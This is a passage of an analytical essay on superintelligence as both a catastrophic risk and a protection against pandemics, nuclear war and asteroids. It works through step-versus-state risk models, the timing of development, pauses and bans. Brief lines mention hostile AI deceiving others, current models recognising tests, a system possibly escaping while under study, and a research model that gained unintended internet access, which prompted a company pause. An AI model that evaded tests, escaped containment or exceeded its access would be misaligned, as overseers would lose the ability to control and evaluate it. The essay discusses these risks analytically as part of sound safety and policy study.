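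A missile shield could make war more likely, even though it only destroys incoming weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a truly effective shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the shield was ready.

Survivors of a war would need much the same help with food as survivors of an asteroid impact. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, which some climate scientists dispute, but much more likely if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. AI-run factories could produce a similar rise, which would make recovery plans based on today's arsenals badly out of date.

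### A hostile AI

People might be unable to keep up with a hostile superintelligence, so a friendly one could be their best defence. It could look for signs of deception in other AI systems, repair the software they might attack, and respond as quickly as they act. Nearly all the protection has to come before a hostile AI takes control, because afterwards there might be nothing left to recover.

Yudkowsky considered several ways such a defence might work. If no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, a majority of friendly systems might contain a few hostile ones, much as police contain criminals. Containing them would be easier still if people could reliably tell which systems were friendly and give those systems revocable power. But if the first AI to reach some threshold could overpower everyone else, that AI would have to be friendly, because nobody would get a second attempt. Yudkowsky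 thought this case was the most likely, which made friendliness a far harder engineering problem.

He also considered deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. A limited AI protects people from an unlimited one only if it can defeat the unlimited AI or stop people from building it. Otherwise, he wrote, developers will sooner or later build a superintelligence, which could be good or bad.

The missing knowledge matters more for hostile AI than for the other three hazards, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably friendly. Protection from a hostile superintelligence is a reason to build a friendly one only if somebody would otherwise build a hostile one. In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that a halt to AI development was unworkable because it would need everyone's cooperation, but he has since come to support an international ban. If a ban could hold, defence against hostile AI would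 depend mostly on political will, as defence against nuclear war does.

### What has to go right

A superintelligence has to be aligned before it can provide any of this help. Developers cannot avoid the problem by giving it only protective work, because that work requires dangerous knowledge and access. An AI that defends against pandemics has to understand how pathogens kill, and one that guards computer networks needs to be able to enter them. An AI that protects people from more hazards could also do more damage if its developers had misjudged its aims.

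The people in charge also have to use superintelligence for protection. A government might vaccinate its own citizens and withhold the vaccine from a rival's, or use its system to find the rival's missile submarines. Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. They might likewise ignore a superintelligent adviser that told them what they did not want to hear.

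A superintelligence that arrives in 2050 cannot stop a pandemic in 2035, and developing it could create new dangers before it can deal with them. Even if it arrives in time, the defences it provides have to keep up with attacks.

### When one discovery helps both sides

Defences have often come long after the weapons they were meant to stop. Yudkowsky points out that people used guns for centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and that armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. He infers that defending against a weapon usually takes more sophisticated technology than the weapon itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar problem with drones. An insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and building and operating a swarm currently costs much less than protecting people from one.

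An attacker needs to find only one weakness, but a defender may have to protect everyone everywhere. A superintelligence would not remove this asymmetry, because it could make both sides better. But defenders usually have far more people and money, and they can often prepare before an attack. Chan and colleagues add that better AI could even make the world more stable where defence has the natural advantage.

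Events in cryptography in late 2026 show how this can work. According to a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there from the start. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

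The discovery gives defenders a reason to repair their systems, but the same knowledge would help an attacker break into them. Cryptographers had already developed new standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The old methods still had to be replaced in a huge number of systems, which is slow work. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

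New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, and someone who copies them today learns to break the encryption ten years from now. If the hospital changes its encryption next year, its new records will be safe, but the copied ones will be exposed for the last ten of those 20 years.

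Officials and companies also had to warn people without helping attackers or causing panic. The NSA called for an immediate move to the new standards, while British officials said there was "no immediate threat". These messages are compatible, because a change that takes years has to start before the danger is immediate. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) said that researchers expected the attacks to improve, and that an organisation's readiness now depended on how easily it could switch algorithms.

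The two companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. As far as anyone knows, defenders were warned first in this case. This happened because two developers chose to report their findings and a replacement was ready. If someone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses had found them first, the same AI abilities would have favored the attacker. A flaw in human biology would also be much harder to repair than a flaw in software, because a fix could not be sent to the whole population as an update.

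### Protection from weaker AI

The models that found the weaknesses were not superintelligent, and people had designed the replacement standards largely without AI. Much of the protection against the other hazards does not need superintelligence either. Governments can buy lamps, telescopes and protective equipment now, and human-level AI could help with vaccine trials, treaty inspections and food production. If factories or money are lacking, advice from a more intelligent AI adds little until someone is willing to build the factories or provide the money.

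A specialised AI may also be safer. Control over a government would not help a system that only searches telescope images for asteroids, and its owners can check its results with further observations. Specialisation does not prevent misuse, though, since software that designs helpful proteins may also design toxic ones. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* makes a related practical case for limits. It argues that to be useful on human timescales, a system has to pick out what is relevant to a particular problem and deal with it efficiently, which does not require every kind of intelligence.

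Even AI systems weaker than superintelligence may persuade some people to consent to protective measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted a couple of months, and follow-up work suggested that it came mainly from the facts the model cited. A health service could use such conversations to answer doubts about a vaccine, but others could use a persuasive model to create those doubts.

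Weaker AI would be enough to protect against many of today's dangers, but perhaps not against weapons designed by a superintelligence. Against those, it might be as little help as Yudkowsky feared. His other argument for superintelligence, that people must reduce every risk almost to zero, is a weaker reason to build it soon. Lamps that halved the risk from pandemics would give people more time to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or to decide against building one, even though the lamps would not make humanity safe for a million years.

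### Which problems can wait

If a superintelligence is likely to solve some problem easily, work on it today may be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching by hand for new drugs, which would help mainly in the years before AI arrives if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

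Other problems arrive too early to be left for a superintelligence to solve. AI may help people seize power, spread false beliefs or make new weapons before any AI can deal with the consequences. A small group that used moderately advanced AI to take over a country would probably also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Of the hazards above, an engineered pandemic is the clearest example, because an attacker could cause one with AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

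Work on some solutions also has to begin before the problem arises. Negotiating a treaty or setting up an institution can take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. Rules written early can also last a long time. The norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later, and the last major treaty on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

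An agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Both options have the same average outcome, but the guarantee removes an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. Once one side has won, it has little reason to share, so the two countries would have to make the agreement in advance and find some way to bind the winner to it.

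In some cases people can postpone the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for the time being, so that a later superintelligence could help decide how to govern settlement there. This would work only if every country able to launch the probes kept to the agreement.

People can also get help from AI sooner by collecting the data it would need or preparing well-defined questions for it. During an intelligence explosion, a few months could determine whether that help came before the danger. Governments would also have to be ready to use it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters in 2025 could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Similar rules could keep a superintelligence's advice from the officials who needed it most.

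## Weighing the two roles against each other

The danger from superintelligence would be greatest around the time people build it, when a misaligned system or an ambitious owner could do irreversible harm. Its protection would add up slowly over the following years, as it prevented pandemics or nuclear wars. Weighing the two roles therefore means comparing one large early risk with many smaller risks spread over later years.

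Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk is one that people run for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch. A step risk, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, explains that state risk grows with time, so there is a standing reason to leave a dangerous state soon. It adds that step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so there is no general presumption for or against postponing the step.

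The same page links natural risks to states and man-made risks to steps, and on that basis attributes most existential risk to steps. The link is loose, since nuclear war is man-made but its risk accumulates each year, as state risks do. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that nature has less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, or about 0.01% over a century. Nearly all the state risk that a superintelligence could remove is therefore man-made.

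### One risk or several

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive affects the total risk. If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could then help people avoid the dangers of advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence too.

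Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk and nanotechnology a 5% risk, which a friendly superintelligence would remove. With superintelligence first, the total is 10%. With nanotechnology first, it is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

The argument holds only if the risk from superintelligence is about the same in either order. If people used the extra decades to halve it, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 9.75%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. Bostrom also lists molecular manufacturing among the technologies that the first superintelligence would probably develop quickly, so building superintelligence first would expose people to the same hazard earlier, though with a far better adviser. That would help only if the adviser, or whoever controls it, could stop others from misusing the technology.

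Bostrom concluded that people could minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Those two aims conflict whenever care takes time, and by 2014 he put more weight on care. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 5*, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which was a big reason he thought rapid progress in computer hardware was undesirable. The ordering argument is compatible with either position because it includes no estimate of how large the risks are.

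### A worked illustration

A small model shows how the sizes matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything.

Suppose that the world without superintelligence has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. Over a century the chance is

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18.1%.

Now suppose that people build superintelligence at the start of the century. This carries a 10% step risk, but if it goes well, it cuts the state risk to 0.01% a year. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then

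1 − 0.90 × 0.9999^100 ≈ 10.9%.

With a 20% step risk it would be 20.8%, worse than never building superintelligence. The two options are equally dangerous when the step risk is

1 − (0.998 ÷ 0.9999)^100 ≈ 17.3%.

In this example, a technology with a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe would still make the century slightly safer. This result depends heavily on the state risk. If the state risk were 0.1% a year instead of 0.2%, the break-even step risk would be only 8.6%, and building superintelligence at a 10% step risk would make the century more dangerous. The result depends just as heavily on the length of time considered. With the original numbers, the break-even step risk is under 4% over 20 years and about 85% over a thousand years.

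People could also build superintelligence later. If they wait ten years, they run the higher state risk for those years and the lower one for the remaining ninety. Starting from a 10% step risk, the delay leaves the total unchanged if the new step risk, s, satisfies

0.998^10 × (1 − s) × 0.9999^90 = 0.90 × 0.9999^100,

which gives s ≈ 8.3%. A ten-year delay therefore pays if it lowers the step risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points. The same answer holds for a horizon of a thousand years, because everything after the tenth year cancels out. Two people who disagree completely about whether superintelligence is better than none could still agree that a ten-year delay is worth it.

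How long to wait depends on how quickly safety improves. If the step risk falls by 10% of its value each year, the best choice is to wait 16 years, by which time it is below 2%. The total risk for the century is then about 5.7%, roughly half the risk of building at once. If the step risk falls by only 2% a year, the best wait is about seven years and hardly changes the total. At 1% a year, waiting increases the total. Comparing only "build it now" with "never build it" therefore leaves out the option that is by far the safest in the first case.

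Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out the general rule. People should keep waiting as long as each year's proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds that year's state risk. In the simplest version, a successful superintelligence removes all other risk, and people should build it once the step risk has fallen to

state risk ÷ (state risk + rate of safety progress).

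With a state risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Yudkowsky's point that small annual risks add up also applies here. If the state risk never falls towards zero, people should eventually build superintelligence however dangerous it is. At 0.1% a year, though, humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years, which leaves a lot of time for safety research.

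### What the illustration leaves out

The worked example assumes that superintelligence removes hazards without adding any. Suppose it also made new weapons cheap, leaving a state risk of 0.1% instead of 0.01%. With a 10% step risk, the total risk would then be 18.6%, slightly higher than without superintelligence, even though the state risk would be half what it was before.

The danger and the protection probably grow together, although the calculation treats them as separate. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it would greatly raise living standards, and it would probably offer the most protection in those circumstances too. A modest system might carry a 2% step risk and lower the state risk only to 0.15% a year, for a total risk of 15.7% over a century. A much more powerful one might carry an 18%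 step risk and lower the state risk to 0.01% a year, for a total of 18.8%. Combining the first system's step risk with the second's state risk would give a total of only 3%, but there may be no system with both.

The state risk could also rise during a delay, for instance if systems slightly weaker than superintelligence helped people make biological weapons. If the state risk were 1% a year during a ten-year delay, the delay would have to remove more than nine of the ten percentage points of step risk to be worthwhile. This is the best argument against stopping just short of superintelligence while leaving every weaker system in use, but a much weaker one against stopping earlier.

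Step risk does not fall by itself either. Ten years of alignment research, with tests that people trust, might lower it a great deal, but it might rise if companies spend those years enlarging their models while governments plan to seize one another's. Nobody has a good measure of how fast step risk changes, and the answer depends on that rate more than on almost anything else.

Published estimates are hard to use in such a model because they often measure something other than step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates the chance that people build superintelligence this century from the chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. A forecaster who puts the risk from superintelligence this century at 7%, and the chance that anyone builds it at 70%, implies a step risk of 10%.

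The word "catastrophe" covers both a war that kills a hundred million people and the end of humanity. Superintelligence might prevent many disasters of the first kind but add a smaller chance of the second. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how much weight people give to future generations.

### What people would risk for growth

Economists have tried to replace such arbitrary choices with evidence of how much people value their own lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long people should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a fixed chance of ending humanity in each year of use.

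An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth around $250,000, judging by what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. That makes a year of life worth about six years' consumption. In Jones's model, people should continue using AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the limit is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because further purchases add less and less to their lives while survival keeps its value.

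How fast it rises depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

A society with these preferences would accept a one in three chance of extinction. With higher risk aversion that is also common in economics (a coefficient of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), it would stop after four and a half years, when consumption had grown 57% and the total risk had reached 4%. Even infinite wealth would not make it accept much more risk, because well-being has an upper limit under such preferences.

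If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit is 5. The ratio is already about 6, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever of these preferences they have. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the calculation cannot be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. But it shows that an error of one percentage point in the annual risk could change the recommended period of use from 40 years to none.

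An important exception arises if AI also cures diseases, because people do not tire of extra life as they do of extra consumption. Jones finds that falling death rates can then justify large existential risks, even for cautious people.

People can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that an American would give about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, if the spending were effective enough. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on first deciding whether superintelligence is good on balance. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential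 Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's earlier model to include pauses and, after a programming error was corrected in 2025, reported that some pauses were worthwhile in that model too.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner start from state risk. In their first model, the annual chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, so total risk depends on how long people spend at each level of technology. Suppose technology must pass through a dangerous stretch before the world becomes safe, and at today's pace this takes a century, with a 0.2% risk each year. The total risk is about 18%. At twice the pace, the stretch takes 50 years and the total risk is about 9.5%.

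Stopping, by contrast, would keep the risk at its present level forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

All this assumes that the dangerous period ends. A version of the model in which a government can sacrifice some consumption for safety gives a reason to expect this. Richer societies are willing to give up more, so risk first rises with technology and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. Faster growth lets people afford strict regulation sooner.

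The gains from faster technological progress can be small. In one numerical example, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A targeted safety measure could easily raise it more.

The conclusion is weaker for step risk. If each new technology is a separate gamble with fixed odds, moving faster brings the gambles forward without changing the total risk. But speed can increase the total if introducing many technologies at once is more dangerous. Stopping new technology would be safest if introducing it were the only source of danger, but the world already contains dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, therefore conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

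That sentence supports building superintelligence quickly less than it may seem to, because the result concerns an acceleration of all technology together, including vaccines, monitoring and everything else that makes people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that speeding up some technologies without others can lower the chance of survival, and they give an example in which it falls to zero. A race to build superintelligence speeds up one technology, possibly the most dangerous one. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, and that the benefits of speed may shrink or reverse if governments regulate badly. Governments that spent the optimal amount on safety would presumably already be spending roughly what Jones recommends.

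### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the subject, considering only the interests of people who already exist. For them, the largest state risk is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He thinks the usual comparison, Russian roulette, is a poor one because a person who refuses to play is safe.

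He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which means about 1,400 years. Building it at once raises average life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x below about 97%. Most of this startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also treats a small chance of an enormously long life as worth a near certainty of early death. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately, and some of his later models allow for this.

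In the models that allow waiting, the best delay depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety progress. A long delay is worthwhile only when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting gains little. For example, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the starting risk is 20% and a little over nine years when it is 50%.

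Some of the answers depend heavily on how people value time. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of only 1% a year, people who value all years of life equally should launch at once. If they value each later year 3% less than the year before, they should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. Technical research on AI could not settle which of these answers is right.

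Bostrom's formula shows how much the acceptable step risk depends on whose interests count. Suppose again that the step risk falls by a tenth each year. If only existing people count, and they face a 2.5% annual chance of death, it is best to stop waiting when the step risk has fallen to about 19%. In the worked illustration, where only a global catastrophe counts as a loss, the figure was below 2%. Someone who accepted every empirical assumption in both models would still have to choose between these two thresholds.

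Giving weight to future people can justify much longer delays. Another 2003 paper by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*, showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they lowered existential risk. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point adds 10,000 years on average. A 20-year delay is trivial by comparison, except for the state risk that accumulates and the people who die in the meantime.

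In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. In an introductory note, he warns that the paper leaves out important factors, including reducing existential risk for its own sake. Apparently he also wrote a reply in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which says he would not defend this point of view as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complex view.

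His more detailed models also support a pause, though a short one at a late stage. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study, with rapid gains for weeks or months, slower ones for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. If so, it would be best to move quickly until such a system exists, then wait some months or a few years before using it widely. Better still, developers could base the length of the pause on safety tests, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This assumes that developers can test a system capable of superintelligence safely and reliably. If models can recognise tests, as current ones often do, or if the system could escape while developers studied it, part of the step risk comes before the pause begins.

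### Whether anyone can choose to wait

In the models, one decision-maker can set the launch date. In practice, a delay lasts only while every developer able to build superintelligence chooses to wait or is prevented from going ahead, so any one of them could end it. In Chalmers's terms, a lasting ban would be a motivational defeater, because people would be able to build superintelligence but would not do so.

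Whoever launches first will tend to be the most optimistic or the most frightened. If ten companies each plan to launch when they think the risk has fallen below 5%, the one with the lowest estimate goes first, and that estimate may be a mistake. Fear leads to an early launch by raising the state risk that an actor perceives. Binder observes that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. By Binder's rule, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of losing a nuclear war would accept a step risk of about 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the step risk falls to 1%.

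Safety research can therefore increase the risk people face. Suppose that the step risk is 12% and nobody dares to launch. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts it to 8%. The frightened government launches, and everyone runs an 8% risk that they would have avoided, or at least greatly reduced, by waiting. Binder does not conclude that researchers should keep safety techniques secret, and secrecy would leave careless developers with worse systems. But the example shows that progress on safety has to be accompanied by restraint in using it.

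A developer that is ahead can use its lead to pause. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no treaty or new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But present leads are only a few months, so the pause would be short.

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop for a shorter time than that. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When training resumed, it ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. With the numbers from the worked illustration, an eleven-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the step risk by more than about 1 in 20,000, and better containment could plausibly do that. Short pauses to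 fix a known fault are therefore well worth making. OpenAI's pause gives little reason to expect one lasting years, because it took less than two weeks and did not depend on what any rival did.

Governments could impose longer delays. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

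An American ban would stop several of the leading developers, but not those in China or elsewhere. Suppose, with the illustration's numbers, that a ban only moved the work abroad, where less careful developers built superintelligence five years later with a step risk of 12% instead of 10%. The total risk over the century would rise from 10.9% to 13.7%. If the five-year delay and some foreign cooperation instead reduced the step risk to 7%, the total would fall to about 8.8%. Whether a national ban is good policy therefore depends on how other countries respond.

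An international ban would deal with this problem but create others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom lists many ways such efforts could go wrong. Signatories might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and go to war. An exemption for national security might move the work into the military. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress when it ended. Enforcement strict enough to prevent all this might require a dangerous amount of government power.

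He also worries that a temporary pause would become permanent. This would raise the total risk in his model, but the possibility alone does not defeat the case for a pause. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve the step risk from 10% to 5%, bringing the total risk for the century down to 7.7%. If the pause never ended, the total would be 18.1%. The pause is still safer than building at once unless its chance of becoming permanent is above about 30%.

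A more limited agreement might be easier to reach. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to dangerous systems, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Neither government would have to give up a lead. They would have to agree on the inspections beforehand, since a few months would leave little time to negotiate them.

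## Whether the dual role should be central to risk assessment

Two governments can agree to stop large training runs for a few months without agreeing on how likely superintelligence is. Somebody who estimates the risk of pandemics over the rest of the century has less freedom. An estimate that leaves superintelligence out assumes, in effect, that it will not arrive or will make no difference. The argument for giving the dual role a central place starts from this point:

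1. There is a non-negligible chance that somebody will build superintelligence within the period assessed.
2. If somebody does, it will substantially raise or lower the probability of most other catastrophes.
3. An estimate is incomplete if it ignores something that may well happen and would change the risk substantially.
4. So an estimate of almost any long-run risk is incomplete if it ignores superintelligence.

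Whether the first premise holds depends on the period considered. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That is still some way from superintelligence, but a century leaves far more time for the remaining steps than a two-year plan does. The second premise is plausible for pandemics and nuclear war, but much less so for asteroids, where telescopes and rockets matter more than intelligence.

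Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that estimates are incomplete. The omission may be minor, as leaving bus fares out of a household budget usually is. Superintelligence would be central only if including it substantially changed the size of the estimates or changed what people should do about them.

### A pandemic estimate taken apart

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30, or 3.3%. He meant this as an overall judgement, so it may already include some allowance for AI, but we can't tell how much from the number alone. Suppose the estimate applies to a world without superintelligence and the risk is spread evenly over the century.

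Now suppose superintelligence arrives in year 30. The first 30 years contribute 1.0 percentage point whatever happens afterwards. If superintelligence cuts the yearly risk by 90%, the remaining 70 years add about 0.2 points, for a total of 1.2%. If it instead makes pathogens so easy to design that the yearly risk doubles, those 70 years add 4.7 points, for a total of 5.7%.

To get one figure, an assessor has to say how likely each world is. With a 40% chance of no superintelligence, 40% for the protective kind and 20% for the harmful kind, the estimate is

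0.4 × 3.3% + 0.4 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 5.7% ≈ 3.0%.

All the figures here except Ord's are invented. With these inputs, the total hardly changes because the good and bad effects nearly cancel out, so someone who wanted only the total could have ignored superintelligence.

Somebody choosing between defences could not ignore how long each one lasts. For example, the choice might be between equipment that halves the risk for 30 years and then wears out, and a permanent system that halves it for the whole century.

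| World | Risk over the century | Points removed by 30-year defence | Points removed by permanent defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 3.3% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Protective superintelligence | 1.2% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Harmful superintelligence | 5.7% | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The temporary equipment does about four-fifths of what the permanent system would do if superintelligence turns out to be protective, but less than a fifth if it turns out to be harmful. A health ministry with a fixed budget would want to know which outcome was more likely, even though the answer barely affects the headline figure.

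The dual role matters only if superintelligence is fairly likely. If its probability were 5% instead of 60%, the total risk would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if every superintelligence were the harmful kind. Ord's own figure is far less precise than that. A "non-negligible" chance of superintelligence is therefore enough to make an estimate incomplete, but superintelligence becomes central only if its probability is perhaps tens of per cent or its effect is much larger than a doubling.

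The example also leaves out the worst case. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in year 30. No pandemic can follow, so the pandemic risk for the century is 1.0%, the lowest figure of all. An assessor who handled each hazard separately would record this as an improvement. The best reason for assessing the hazards together is that superintelligence can shift risk from one hazard to another.

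### What official assessments count

Existing assessments mostly keep the hazards separate. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, surveys the risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for reducing them. Its 2025 edition discussed protective uses where the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, as in cybersecurity. But weighing all the benefits of AI was outside its scope, and it did not estimate how AI would change the total risk of a pandemic or a war.

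The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%. It listed AI separately as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over a long time, alongside others such as antimicrobial resistance. The register covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for deliberate attacks. Leaving out a protective superintelligence is reasonable over such short periods, but harder to defend when officials use the same kind of list to plan laboratories or treaties that will last for decades.

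AI companies' safety frameworks are narrower still. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI's own improvement. A model that reached a certain level in any of these areas needed safeguards before release. OpenAI could not offset a model's dangerous skill in virology with the vaccines it might help design.

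That is a good rule, because the company deciding on a release would also estimate its benefits, and it stands to make money from the release. Similarly, an inspector does not pass a weak bridge just because ambulances use it. Considering the dual role is more useful for a government dividing its money and attention between vaccines, treaties and AI safety than for a company deciding whether one model is safe to sell.

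Even people who believe strongly in both roles tend to describe them separately. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote one essay about the benefits of powerful AI and later another about its risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026).

### Thorstad's low credence

Thorstad would reject the first premise if it meant a rapid intelligence explosion, which he thinks improbable because its assumptions about growth lack support. He argues that the idea of an explosion helped shift charitable giving in the effective altruism movement away from global health and towards preventing an AI catastrophe. He says it also makes some proposals look extremely urgent, such as "windfall clauses", which would require AI companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks people who are less confident in an explosion should still consider windfall clauses, but treat them as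 less urgent.

Credence in superintelligence does matter for priorities of this kind. Suppose that a donor can either save 200 lives for certain or pay for research that would lower the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10 million, but only if superintelligence is coming this century. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the research would then save 800 lives on average. At a 50% chance of superintelligence it is worth 400 lives, and at 5% it is worth 40. The donor should therefore choose the research if the chance is above 25%. Counting future generations would make that threshold far lower, so the dispute about priorities is partly about whether to count them.

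Thorstad says that anyone arguing for existential risk without an intelligence explosion has three extra things to prove. If AI improves slowly, competitors have time to catch up, so it is less clear that one system could dominate the world. If AI is less powerful, it is less clear that it could destroy humanity. He notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it, since they will know more and be richer.

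None of this makes superintelligence unlikely within a century. His objections to sustained, accelerating growth are compatible with a slow arrival, and the argument for making the dual role central doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But his point about waiting applies especially to slow arrivals. Safety work designed for one kind of AI may be useless for the next, just as methods for hand-written expert systems would be useless for today's neural networks.

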